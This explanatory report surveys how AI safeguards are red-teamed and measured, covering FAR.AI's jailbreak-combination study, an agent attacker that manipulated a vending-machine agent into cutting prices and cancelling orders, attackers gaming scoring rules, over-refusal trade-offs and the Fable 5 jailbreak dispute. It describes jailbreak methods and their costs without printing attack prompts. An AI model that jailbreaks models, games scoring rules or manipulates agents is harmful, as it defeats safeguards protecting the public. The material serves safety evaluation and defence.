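Fixed test sets, or benchmarks, are most useful for comparing models. The Artificial Analysis safety index, for example, combines four public test sets with one of its own, which checks whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. But developers can train against public attacks, which makes a good score less informative. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reduces this problem by keeping its test items private and taking attacks from public competitions. For models released in November 2026, it estimates that a single attempt has a 5.7% chance of getting past the chemical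 weapons safeguards of Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance for GPT-6.2 Astra. Software can also write new tests for each run. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes one such tool, which revealed substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed sets did.

Random recombination takes a list of known techniques and combines them at random. The share that succeeds is an estimate of how common working combinations are. The method can't find a technique that isn't on the list, and it doesn't use near misses to guide later attempts.

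Adaptive search changes an attack in response to what the target does. It can find weaknesses that nobody had listed, and researchers have used automated search to defeat strongly filtered systems. However, adaptive search needs many queries to a live system, and what it finds may not work on other models. A failed search shows only that that particular search found nothing within its budget.

Human testers adapt too, usually over far fewer attempts. They can also notice problems nobody asked them to look for, as OpenAI's testers did when GPT-4o imitated a user's voice. However, *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) points out that the cost of human testing limits the number and variety of tests.

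### FAR.AI's comparison of chance and expertise

The study behind FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard compared jailbreaks assembled at random with jailbreaks assembled by a person. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from published research, public code and online forums. These can form more than 100 million valid combinations. A program picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from the same blocks. The red-teamer had to cover 23 basic approaches about evenly and did not tailor the combinations to any model.

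The team tried all 1,500 combinations on four models, using harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests, half of them technically detailed and half with an obvious harmful purpose. To save money, the team first tried each combination on 8 requests per domain, then on 24. If a combination failed on more than half, the team dropped it for that model and domain. It tried the remaining combinations on all 72 requests. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

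| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000, if one exists |

The expert's advantage is larger in rates than in counts, because the expert made half as many combinations. Against Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, about 12 times the 6.3% rate for random combinations. Against Gemini, the expert's rate was 46%, about 26 times the random rate of 1.8%.

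The true counts may be higher still. An automated grader decided whether each reply complied, was relevant and contained enough harmful detail. When the team checked 600 replies by hand, they found that the grader had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. A jailbreak needs at least 54 successes out of 72 to count as universal, so missed successes could easily keep one below the threshold, while a few false positives would rarely push one over it.

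The expert relied on a small set of building blocks that tended to help, and left out many that made no difference or made an attack worse. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in several domains. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, thinks people are still better than automated search at telling which patterns will generalise and which happen to work in only one place, according to the notes to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview. Software could learn some of that knowledge, however, since the random trials showed which blocks helped. FAR.AI's study tested only one expert. It also didn't compare the expert with a program that learned from its results, so it can't show how much of the expert's advantage would remain against such a program.

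Timm and colleagues then asked whether the expert had found different weaknesses from the random attacks. They ranked the ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five domains twice, first by how often random attacks succeeded and then by how often the expert's did. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order, so the expert's attacks did best where random attacks already did well. Expertise made attacks on the same weak points much more effective but did not uncover new kinds of weakness.

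This finding is narrow because both sets of attacks used the same 67 building blocks, so the expert had little opportunity to find anything new. An expert who could invent techniques, read the replies and try again might have found weaknesses that random search missed.

Neither approach found a universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, though Grok and Gemini had them in the other four domains. The expert had found ten in biology for the earlier Grok 4.3 and found none for Grok 4.5, but in every other domain Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Gleave thinks biology is better protected partly because companies worked on it first, and partly because dangerous questions are easier to separate from harmless ones than in chemistry, where much of the knowledge needed to make a weapon also has ordinary industrial uses.

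### What the prices mean

The $58 and $278 figures are averages. FAR.AI divided its spending on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The averages imply that it spent roughly $3,700 in total on these attacks against Grok and $5,000 against Gemini.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and ten versions of the same idea are less useful than ten different ideas. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who tries combinations one at a time, tests each on 8 requests, confirms the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that passes. The cost is approximately:

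price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

The number of combinations tried includes a correction for near-duplicates. On this measure, a universal jailbreak for Grok cost $102 to $206 in the four domains where Grok failed, and one for Gemini cost $307 to $581. If the attacker skipped the short test and ran every combination on the full set, the cost rose to $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The cost therefore depends a good deal on how sensibly the attacker searches. The order of the models stayed the same when FAR.AI varied its assumptions.

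The lower bound of $14,000 is calculated differently, because there were no jailbreaks to average. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all combinations probably would, since at that rate a search of 1,000 would find none only 5% of the time. An attacker would then expect to try more than 300 before finding one, and the bound is an estimate of what such a search would cost. It depends on how much testing FAR.AI did, and a model that barely resisted every attack would get the same bound as one nearly impossible to break. Grok and Gemini, for example, have the same bound in biology as Claude and GPT.

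Comparing $58 with $14,000 therefore sets an average against a modelled bound. If the modelled attacker is used for both, the bound is still about 70 to 140 times Grok's cost in the domains where Grok failed, so FAR.AI's conclusion that the models differ by around a hundredfold still holds.

These prices cover only model usage, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Someone starting from nothing would also need time to build the tools, and might lose accounts. But random search is a poor way to attack, and an expert could probably find a jailbreak for less. The prices are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend. The team also didn't check whether the dangerous answers were accurate.

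### The Minimal Standard and the missing attacks

FAR.AI used the same set of techniques to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must have safeguards that stop any known or easily found version of these attacks from reliably getting usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that competitors already block, but passing doesn't show that a model is secure, because the standard covers only some attacks and some kinds of harm. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing. The second use seems particularly sensible, since an automated test could identify the weakest models and leave scarce expert time for the rest.

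The largest omission is adaptive search, which Timm and colleagues plan to add later. They left it out because running it for so many combinations and requests would have taken more resources than they had. They acknowledge it can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where attacks prepared in advance stop making progress. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore come from a test without the attacks most likely to break them. In the interview, Gleave estimated that breaking OpenAI's or Anthropic's best safeguards takes a determined expert weeks.

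### People against earlier tools

In 2024, people clearly outperformed the automated attacks then in common use. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced testers at Scale AI attack four defended versions of a small Llama model. Up to three testers attempted each of 240 harmful tasks, spending at most 30 minutes each. On the three defences that allowed a direct comparison, the testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

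The human attackers, however, could hold a conversation, while the automated attacks could send only one message, and about 92% of the human successes took more than one turn. The study therefore shows that single-message tests missed serious weaknesses, but it doesn't show how much of the gap came from human skill. Li and colleagues advise caution about the comparison because the set-ups differed.

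The same testers found biology harder. Li and colleagues gave them questions about dangerous biological knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model. None of the testers had technical experience in biosecurity, and they struggled within 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit and let them work for 240 hours in total. They still beat the combined automated attacks by 25.6 points, but they succeeded less often than on the general tasks. Li and colleagues suspect that an attacker may need knowledge of the subject to recover highly technical information.

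A year later, the security company Dreadnode analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 public challenges, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*). People who used any automation eventually solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

Those who used automation also made many more attempts, averaging 472.5 per automated session compared with 8 per manual one. Participants chose their own methods, and someone who can write a program to attack a chatbot may be better at attacking chatbots in general. Mulla and colleagues counted people who mixed the two methods as automated. Those people solved 63.1% of their challenges, compared with 76.9% for those who used only automation. They may have turned to automation only after failing to solve a hard challenge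 by hand, so the lower rate doesn't show that human involvement made the software less effective.

Successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes, while successful automated ones took 11.6. This comparison is also biased, since few people write a program for a challenge they can solve in two minutes. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people look for promising ideas and then use software to try many variations on them.

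Even a well-run contest between people and software would be hard to interpret. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open competitions attract beginners as well as experts, so average results may understate human skill. An automated tool may also make thousands of times as many attempts as a person, and so look inefficient per attempt even if it finishes sooner. The outcome could therefore depend on whether researchers count successes per attempt, per hour or per dollar.

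The two approaches also miss different attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that people often overlook strange-looking inputs that automated methods find. Automated methods, in turn, did not find some strategies that people discovered and that worked on many models.

### AI agents as testers

By 2026, an automated attacker could write an attack, try it on the target and revise it based on the response, rather than just send variations on a prompt. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, which OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. During training, OpenAI rewarded the model for causing failures and rewarded a group of defending models for resisting the attacks and finishing their own tasks. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks, much as Perez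 and colleagues' red model had in 2022. Training against many defenders produced more varied attacks.

OpenAI then tested GPT-Red as an attacker against GPT-5.1, using scenarios from the prompt injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues organised. The company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports a success rate of 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. GPT-5.5, which had no special training in attacks, roughly matched people when it had to submit an attack untested, and did much better when it could try drafts on the target. Part of GPT-Red's advantage therefore probably comes from trial and error.

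The human figure covers everyone who entered an open competition, and the best entrants may have done far better. The test also included only prompt injection. GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, images and long conversations, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would find a universal jailbreak for weapons. Wallace and colleagues warn that people may still find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

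An early version of GPT-Red, however, discovered a kind of prompt injection that was new to OpenAI, although other researchers found it independently at about the same time. This is the clearest evidence that software can come up with new attacks rather than only repeat people's ideas. The attack worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. After OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training, the rate fell below 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

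GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents as well, and cancel another customer's order. People chose those goals, described the system and supplied the simulation.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) proposes a similar division of work, in which an agent runs the tests and a person decides the strategy. It cites a 2025 benchmark of 70 security challenges. The best models tested, which are now more than a year old, solved up to 61% of the challenges and were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on some difficult ones.

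### Which skills still matter

The skill of wording individual attacks appears to be losing value fastest. Software can already write good prompt injections and cheaply find jailbreaks for weakly protected models. For the best-protected models, the evidence still suggests that experts matter, though they work with automated tools rather than compete with them.

People still do much of the design and judgement. In FAR.AI's study, people defined the domains, and two specialists reviewed each technically detailed request. In chemistry and explosives, the specialists partly disagreed about which requests were clearly harmful. Members of the red team judged the 600 replies used to check the grader. Where they and the grader disagreed, reviewers looked again without knowing either verdict, and changed 18 of 84 human labels. After these corrections, the grader had still missed a third of the successful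 attacks in biology.

Automated attackers make this judgement more important, because they can learn to satisfy the scoring rule without causing a real failure. In OpenAI's experiments, attackers exploited ambiguous instructions, so the scoring program recorded a violation when the model had done nothing a person would object to. OpenAI uses programs and language models to reject invalid attacks, and its researchers examine how well those checks work.

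But software is taking over parts of the design as well. A language model drafted FAR.AI's requests and the criteria for scoring replies, and three other models rated the technically detailed requests before the specialists saw them. The published contests reveal little about how far this can go, because they gave people and software the same goals and compared how often each succeeded. They didn't test who was better at choosing the goals or recognising dangerous replies. Without that comparison, the claim that human skill is moving into design and judgement rests mainly on how teams currently divide their work.

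## How the strength of safeguards is measured

The most common measure of a safeguard is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a response judged harmful. If 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate is 2%. The rate depends on which requests and attacks the testers choose, what they count as one attempt, and how they grade the responses. It gives every success the same weight, unless the testers rate severity separately.

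Two tests with the same name can measure different things. HarmBench is a set of 400 harmful requests, on subjects from cybercrime to chemical weapons. The original test combines each request with 16 methods of attack. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard sends the requests as they are and grades the responses with a different classifier, as the Stanford AIMS Lab explains in *HarmBench*. The original score therefore measures resistance to jailbreaks, while the HELM score measures whether a model refuses plain requests.

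### Repeated attempts

Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of success each time. One attempt will probably fail, but an attacker can keep trying. The chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

For n attempts with a success rate of p, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

This formula overstates the risk when attempts aren't independent, and repeats of the same request usually aren't. In December 2026 Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published a test of 15 open-weight models working as agents. It chose 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, and each model attempted each request five times in an isolated environment. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the models complied in about 15% of runs on average. When Arena counted a request as a failure if the model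 complied in any of the five runs, the average rose to 28.8%.

The weakest model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs and complied at least once with 68.3% of requests. If the runs had been independent, each with a 44.2% chance of compliance, the second figure would have been about 95%. The model apparently refused some requests almost every time and complied with others almost every time. Repeating a request therefore helps an attacker less than the formula for independent runs suggests, though rewording it might help more. Arena's test did not include a person reacting to refusals.

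Success rates vary between attackers as well as between requests. In one set of competition results from Gray Swan, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. Only 1,179 people, or 26%, succeeded at least once. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages, which would make at least one success almost certain if every message had a 2.8% chance. Skill probably explains part of the difference between participants, and persistence may too, since many could have given up after a few messages.

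### Tests that find no failures

FAR.AI found no working jailbreak among 1,000 random combinations, but it could still estimate how common one might be. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Testers who see no successes can therefore rule out rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. For 1,000 attempts, this upper limit is about 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 attempts without a success.

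An attack success rate of 0.3% can still be dangerous. At that rate, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 230 independent attempts, which software can make cheaply.

The upper limit is too optimistic if the attempts are closely related. Testers who ask each of ten questions a hundred times learn a lot about those questions, but much less about the whole subject than they would from asking 1,000 different ones.

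The upper limit also covers only the attacks that the testers tried. For example, sending more plain requests to DeepSeek V4 Pro would have lowered the limit without revealing the attacks that nearly always worked.

Testers can look for this problem by running the same requests with and without attacks. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, do so in a benchmark for MLCommons, an industry consortium. They calculate:

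resilience gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack

Both shares come from the same grader, so some of its errors may cancel out. But the gap can mislead when it is reported alone. A model whose safe replies fall from 60% to 55% has a smaller gap than one whose safe replies fall from 99% to 89%, but the second model is much safer in both tests. The benchmark also uses only publicly known jailbreaks, so a small gap doesn't show that a model would resist a new one.

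### Errors by the grader

Most tests produce too many replies for people to read, so software grades them. A grader can miss a real success or count a failed attack as a success. Let s be the share of real successes that it recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts. If the true success rate is p, then:

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

When FAR.AI checked its grader by hand, it found that the grader recorded 76.4% of successful attacks (s) and 2.3% of failed ones (f) as successes. At those rates, a model with weak safeguards and a true attack success rate of 50% would have a measured rate of about 39%. A model with strong safeguards and a true rate of 1% would have a measured rate of about 3%, and three quarters of the recorded successes would be grading errors. The grader would therefore make the weak model look safer than it is and the strong one look less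 safe.

A team that knows s and f can correct the rate by solving the equation for p. But for a strong model, a small error in f can change the corrected rate a lot. If f were really 3% instead of 2.3%, the strong model's corrected rate would fall from 1% to about 0.06%. People therefore need to check a strong model's recorded successes by hand, which is practical because there are few of them. They also need to check some of the apparent failures to find successes that the grader missed.

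Developers can choose which of a grader's errors to make less common, as they can with a filter. Goel and colleagues tuned their grader to avoid passing unsafe replies as safe, at the risk of marking more safe replies as unsafe. That suits a company deciding whether to release a model, but it can make the measured attack success rate too high.

### One set of replies, eight graders

Graders may also disagree because they apply different definitions of harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Sixty-six of these used attack success rates, but only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the grading software.

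The researchers then combined 520 harmful requests with two attacks and two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to produce 2,080 replies. They gave the same replies to eight graders that these papers had used. One grader looked for refusal phrases, three were classifiers, and four were prompts that told GPT-4o how to judge the replies. One of the researchers also labelled the 1,040 replies to the weaker attack, following written rules, and found 48 successes.

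All eight graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, and nearly all of those were failed attacks. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successful attacks. The refusal-phrase search and the three classifiers compared with the human labels as follows.

| Grader | Successes it counted | Also successes in the human labels | Human-labelled successes it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
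| Search for refusal phrases | 68 | 41 | 7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 45 | 3 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 13 | 35 |

OpenAI Moderation picked 58 replies and humans picked 48, but only 13 replies appear in both sets. A grader's overall rate can therefore look about right even when it has picked mostly the wrong replies.

The choice of grader also affected which model looked weaker. By the human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of those to Llama-3, a difference small enough to be chance. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, mostly because it missed successful requests for misinformation from Llama-3. OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% for Llama-2 and 7.7% for Llama-3, mostly because it flagged Llama-3's refusals when they mentioned bombs or other weapons. Only OpenAI Moderation's difference remained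 statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

Changing the scoring rule can change the result even if the judge stays the same. One judge rated harm from 1 to 5. Wan and colleagues found a success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more as successes, and 1.3% when they counted only scores of 5.

The other attack, however, was far more successful under all eight graders, by 58 to 91 percentage points. Differences that large remain when the grader changes, while a difference of two or three points may not. The human labels come from one person judging replies from two old models, so they are better for showing where graders disagree than for deciding which grader is best. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state their definition of harm, check the grader against a small labelled sample, and consider reporting results from more than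 one grader.

### Replies that comply but don't help

A model can comply with a dangerous request and still give a useless answer. Wan and colleagues therefore assess separately whether a reply does what was asked and whether it could cause harm. In their rules for human labelling, the weight given to each question depends on the subject. Steps for making a weapon counted as a success even if they wouldn't work, but fake news counted only if it could plausibly cause harm. In one case, Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged the story for violence, while two other graders treated it as a parody.

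A grader needs to know what a useful answer would contain. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark of risks to national security and public safety, therefore gives its graders separate criteria for each request. Graders can use such criteria to tell a detailed answer from a vague one, but whoever writes them must know enough about the subject. Human graders are also limited by what they know. Wan and colleagues note that a programmer can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about a country they know little about.

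An agent's final reply may not show what it did. In 29.5% of cases in Arena's test, models refused only after they had used a tool. A grader that read only the refusal would miss the tool use, which in a real system might have sent a message or changed a file.

Compliance is also an imperfect guide to risk because an attacker may not understand a correct answer. The UK AI Security Institute warns that its compliance measure doesn't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. But it reports that the answers it gets with universal jailbreaks are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so inaccuracy provides little protection against the institute's experts.

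### Hours of expert work

An attack success rate doesn't measure how hard the attack was to find. One model might fail 95% of the time against a jailbreak that took ten people a month to develop, while another might fail just as often against one that anyone can copy from a website. The institute therefore also measures how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak.

The institute's first trends report compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than 7 hours and a new universal jailbreak, about 40 times the effort. The final attacks worked about equally well, so their success rates alone would not have shown the improvement. By then, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

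Each measured time comes from a single search, so luck could affect it. If experts found jailbreaks at random moments, at the same average rate for both systems, one search would take at least 40 times as long as the other about 5% of the time. That assumption is pessimistic. Real searches are probably less random, because experts build on what they learn. The second system resisted the public attacks that would have made a search quick, which is better evidence of progress than the exact ratio between the times.

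In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This doesn't show that safeguards had weakened since the seven-hour result, because that result was for biology, which is easier to safeguard than hacking. Six hours for a team may also be many more person-hours. When reporters watched the institute attack another chatbot, four experts worked together and used software to send thousands of prompts.

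The institute's results varied widely between companies. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. This was partly because companies invested unequally in safeguards, and partly because some had not put their most advanced safeguards on every model. Results also varied within a single subject, with models answering some malicious requests without any jailbreak. A single jailbreak time for a whole company, or even for one subject such as biology, can therefore be misleading.

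How quickly safeguards can be broken also depends on the kind of access. Experts broke open-weight models about as quickly as poorly defended closed models, and much faster than well-defended closed ones. A company can also weaken its own safeguards by offering fuller access to a closed model, such as letting customers train it further or use it without some of the filters.

The number of hours also depends on who is testing. An expert may already have suitable tools and know which weaknesses to try first, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its own staff. OpenAI also exempted the institute's testers from account bans, which saves time. The figure covers only the time taken to discover a jailbreak first. Once someone publishes it, the next person may need only minutes to copy it, unless the company has fixed the weakness.

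Long searches without success need the same caution as runs of failed attempts. Anthropic's testers spent about 1,736 hours on the company's 2026 filters without finding a universal jailbreak. If testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about one per 580 hours. But those testers had different skills and goals from the institute's experts, so the filters weren't necessarily 80 times as hard to break as the system that took seven hours. The dollar costs in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* depend less on one person's skill but still depend on the testers' tools.

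### Why refusals of harmless requests count

The prototype of Anthropic's filters withstood a long contest but refused 44% of ordinary traffic. Such a system would score highly if evaluators measured only its resistance to attacks, but few people would want to use it.

For chemical and biological weapons, Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker measures only successful attacks, whether they take one message or a conversation. It covers 54 models, and the table gives the chance of success per attempt for three from November 2026.

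| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan also publishes success rates from its competitions, where people invent their own attacks. In the 16–27 November competition, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Both kinds of result help compare how well models resist attacks, but a model that refused everything would score a perfect 0%.

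Artificial Analysis's Safety Index, launched in December 2026, combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives more weight to refusals. The harmless requests come from the same subjects as the harmful ones, so a model can't score well by refusing a whole subject. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as weapons of mass destruction and child abuse, because the right response is more debatable for other harms. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated attacks.

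The two measures can therefore rank the same models differently. A model that resists common techniques but fails against Gray Swan's attacks would do better on the index, while one that resists both but refuses many harmless requests would do better on the tracker.

The FORTRESS benchmark, a version of which is part of the index, shows how much the harmless requests can matter. It gives each model one score for the potential risk of its answers to harmful requests and another for how often it refuses harmless ones. Scale Labs reports these scores in *FORTRESS* for several models current in 2025. Lower scores are better in both columns.

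| Model | Risk score | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

The four models rank in opposite order on the two scores. Subtracting each score from 100 and taking a weighted average combines them into one number. With equal weights, o1 gets 86.6 and Claude gets 82.1. Claude scores higher than o1 only if the risk score has more than about 69% of the weight. A model that refused everything would get 50 with equal weights, but if risk had 80% of the weight it would get 80, close to o1's 81.6 at the same weighting.

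Plain requests can produce a similar reversal. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) includes HELM results from late 2025 in which GPT-5 scored 0.98 on HarmBench and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65. But Gemini scored slightly higher than GPT-5, 0.99 to 0.97, on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous.

The right weight, like the right threshold for a filter, depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. A weight suited to questions about weapons could favour a model that refuses to help defenders, so a hospital choosing a model to find flaws in its own network should look at the two rates separately.

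## What happens after a failure is found

After a failure is found, the developer has to confirm it, judge how serious it is, change the safeguards and test the change. The people involved also have to decide how much to publish. Software companies have long had routines for this, but AI developers are still working theirs out. In June 2026, a dispute over one finding made a leading model unavailable to its users for nearly three weeks.

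### Confirming and reporting a finding

The developer confirms a jailbreak by repeating it on the same version of the model with the same settings, which shows whether it works reliably or succeeded by luck. Varying the wording shows how broadly it works. Sending the same request to other models also helps. If a weaker model that anyone can use gives the same answer, the jailbreak reveals a fault in the safeguard but gives an attacker almost nothing new.

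Testers usually report a failure to the developer first, because only the developer can repair the safeguards on a model it hosts. But the same jailbreak may work on competitors' models, and a jailbroken model may have found a real flaw in another company's software, which that company needs to fix. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems and better ways to pass each report to everyone the flaw affects.

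### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Only a small group of trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, for defensive security work. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the US government of the Fable launch several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

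Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and got past its cybersecurity safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that the news reached the government almost by accident. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

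On Friday 12 June, at about 1 p.m. in Washington, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. In a letter soon after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls that required Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national could use either model. US rules treat giving a model to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had used export controls to stop a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

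Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained the filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Researchers at CAISI also tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them extraordinarily strong.

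The dispute changed how later models reached the public. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter in which Lutnick reportedly recorded Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. In late June the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI complied, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

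### Did the finding justify the order?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, defended the order. By his account, which Nolan reports, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls. An official told Axios that the government did not see other models as the same threat because none on the market was as capable as Mythos. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said that the White House had never raised the matter with it.

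Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave access to no special capabilities. On the day of the order, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and it objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow jailbreak. When Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit.

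Katie Moussouris, who created the Pentagon's first bug bounty, reached a similar view after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped to repair it. The researchers needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this routine defensive work and argues that no developer could block it without making the model worse at defence.

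Sacks's argument is largely about how Anthropic responded, while Anthropic and Moussouris argue that the jailbreak gave away little. Anthropic has the better public evidence on severity, because it compared named models on the tasks in Amazon's report and the government has published nothing that contradicts the results. But Amazon used known flaws. Repeating its tests shows that Fable 5 had no advantage on those flaws, but doesn't show what the model might have done on harder ones with the same technique. Outsiders could not check either side's account, because the report was private and Moussouris seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it.

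Even if the finding was serious, the order may have been the wrong way to respond. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground", partly because it relied on powers that lawmakers had not designed for publicly available AI systems. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government.

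### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. Once Fable 5 was back, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (none, or informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

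Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Other available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of attack |
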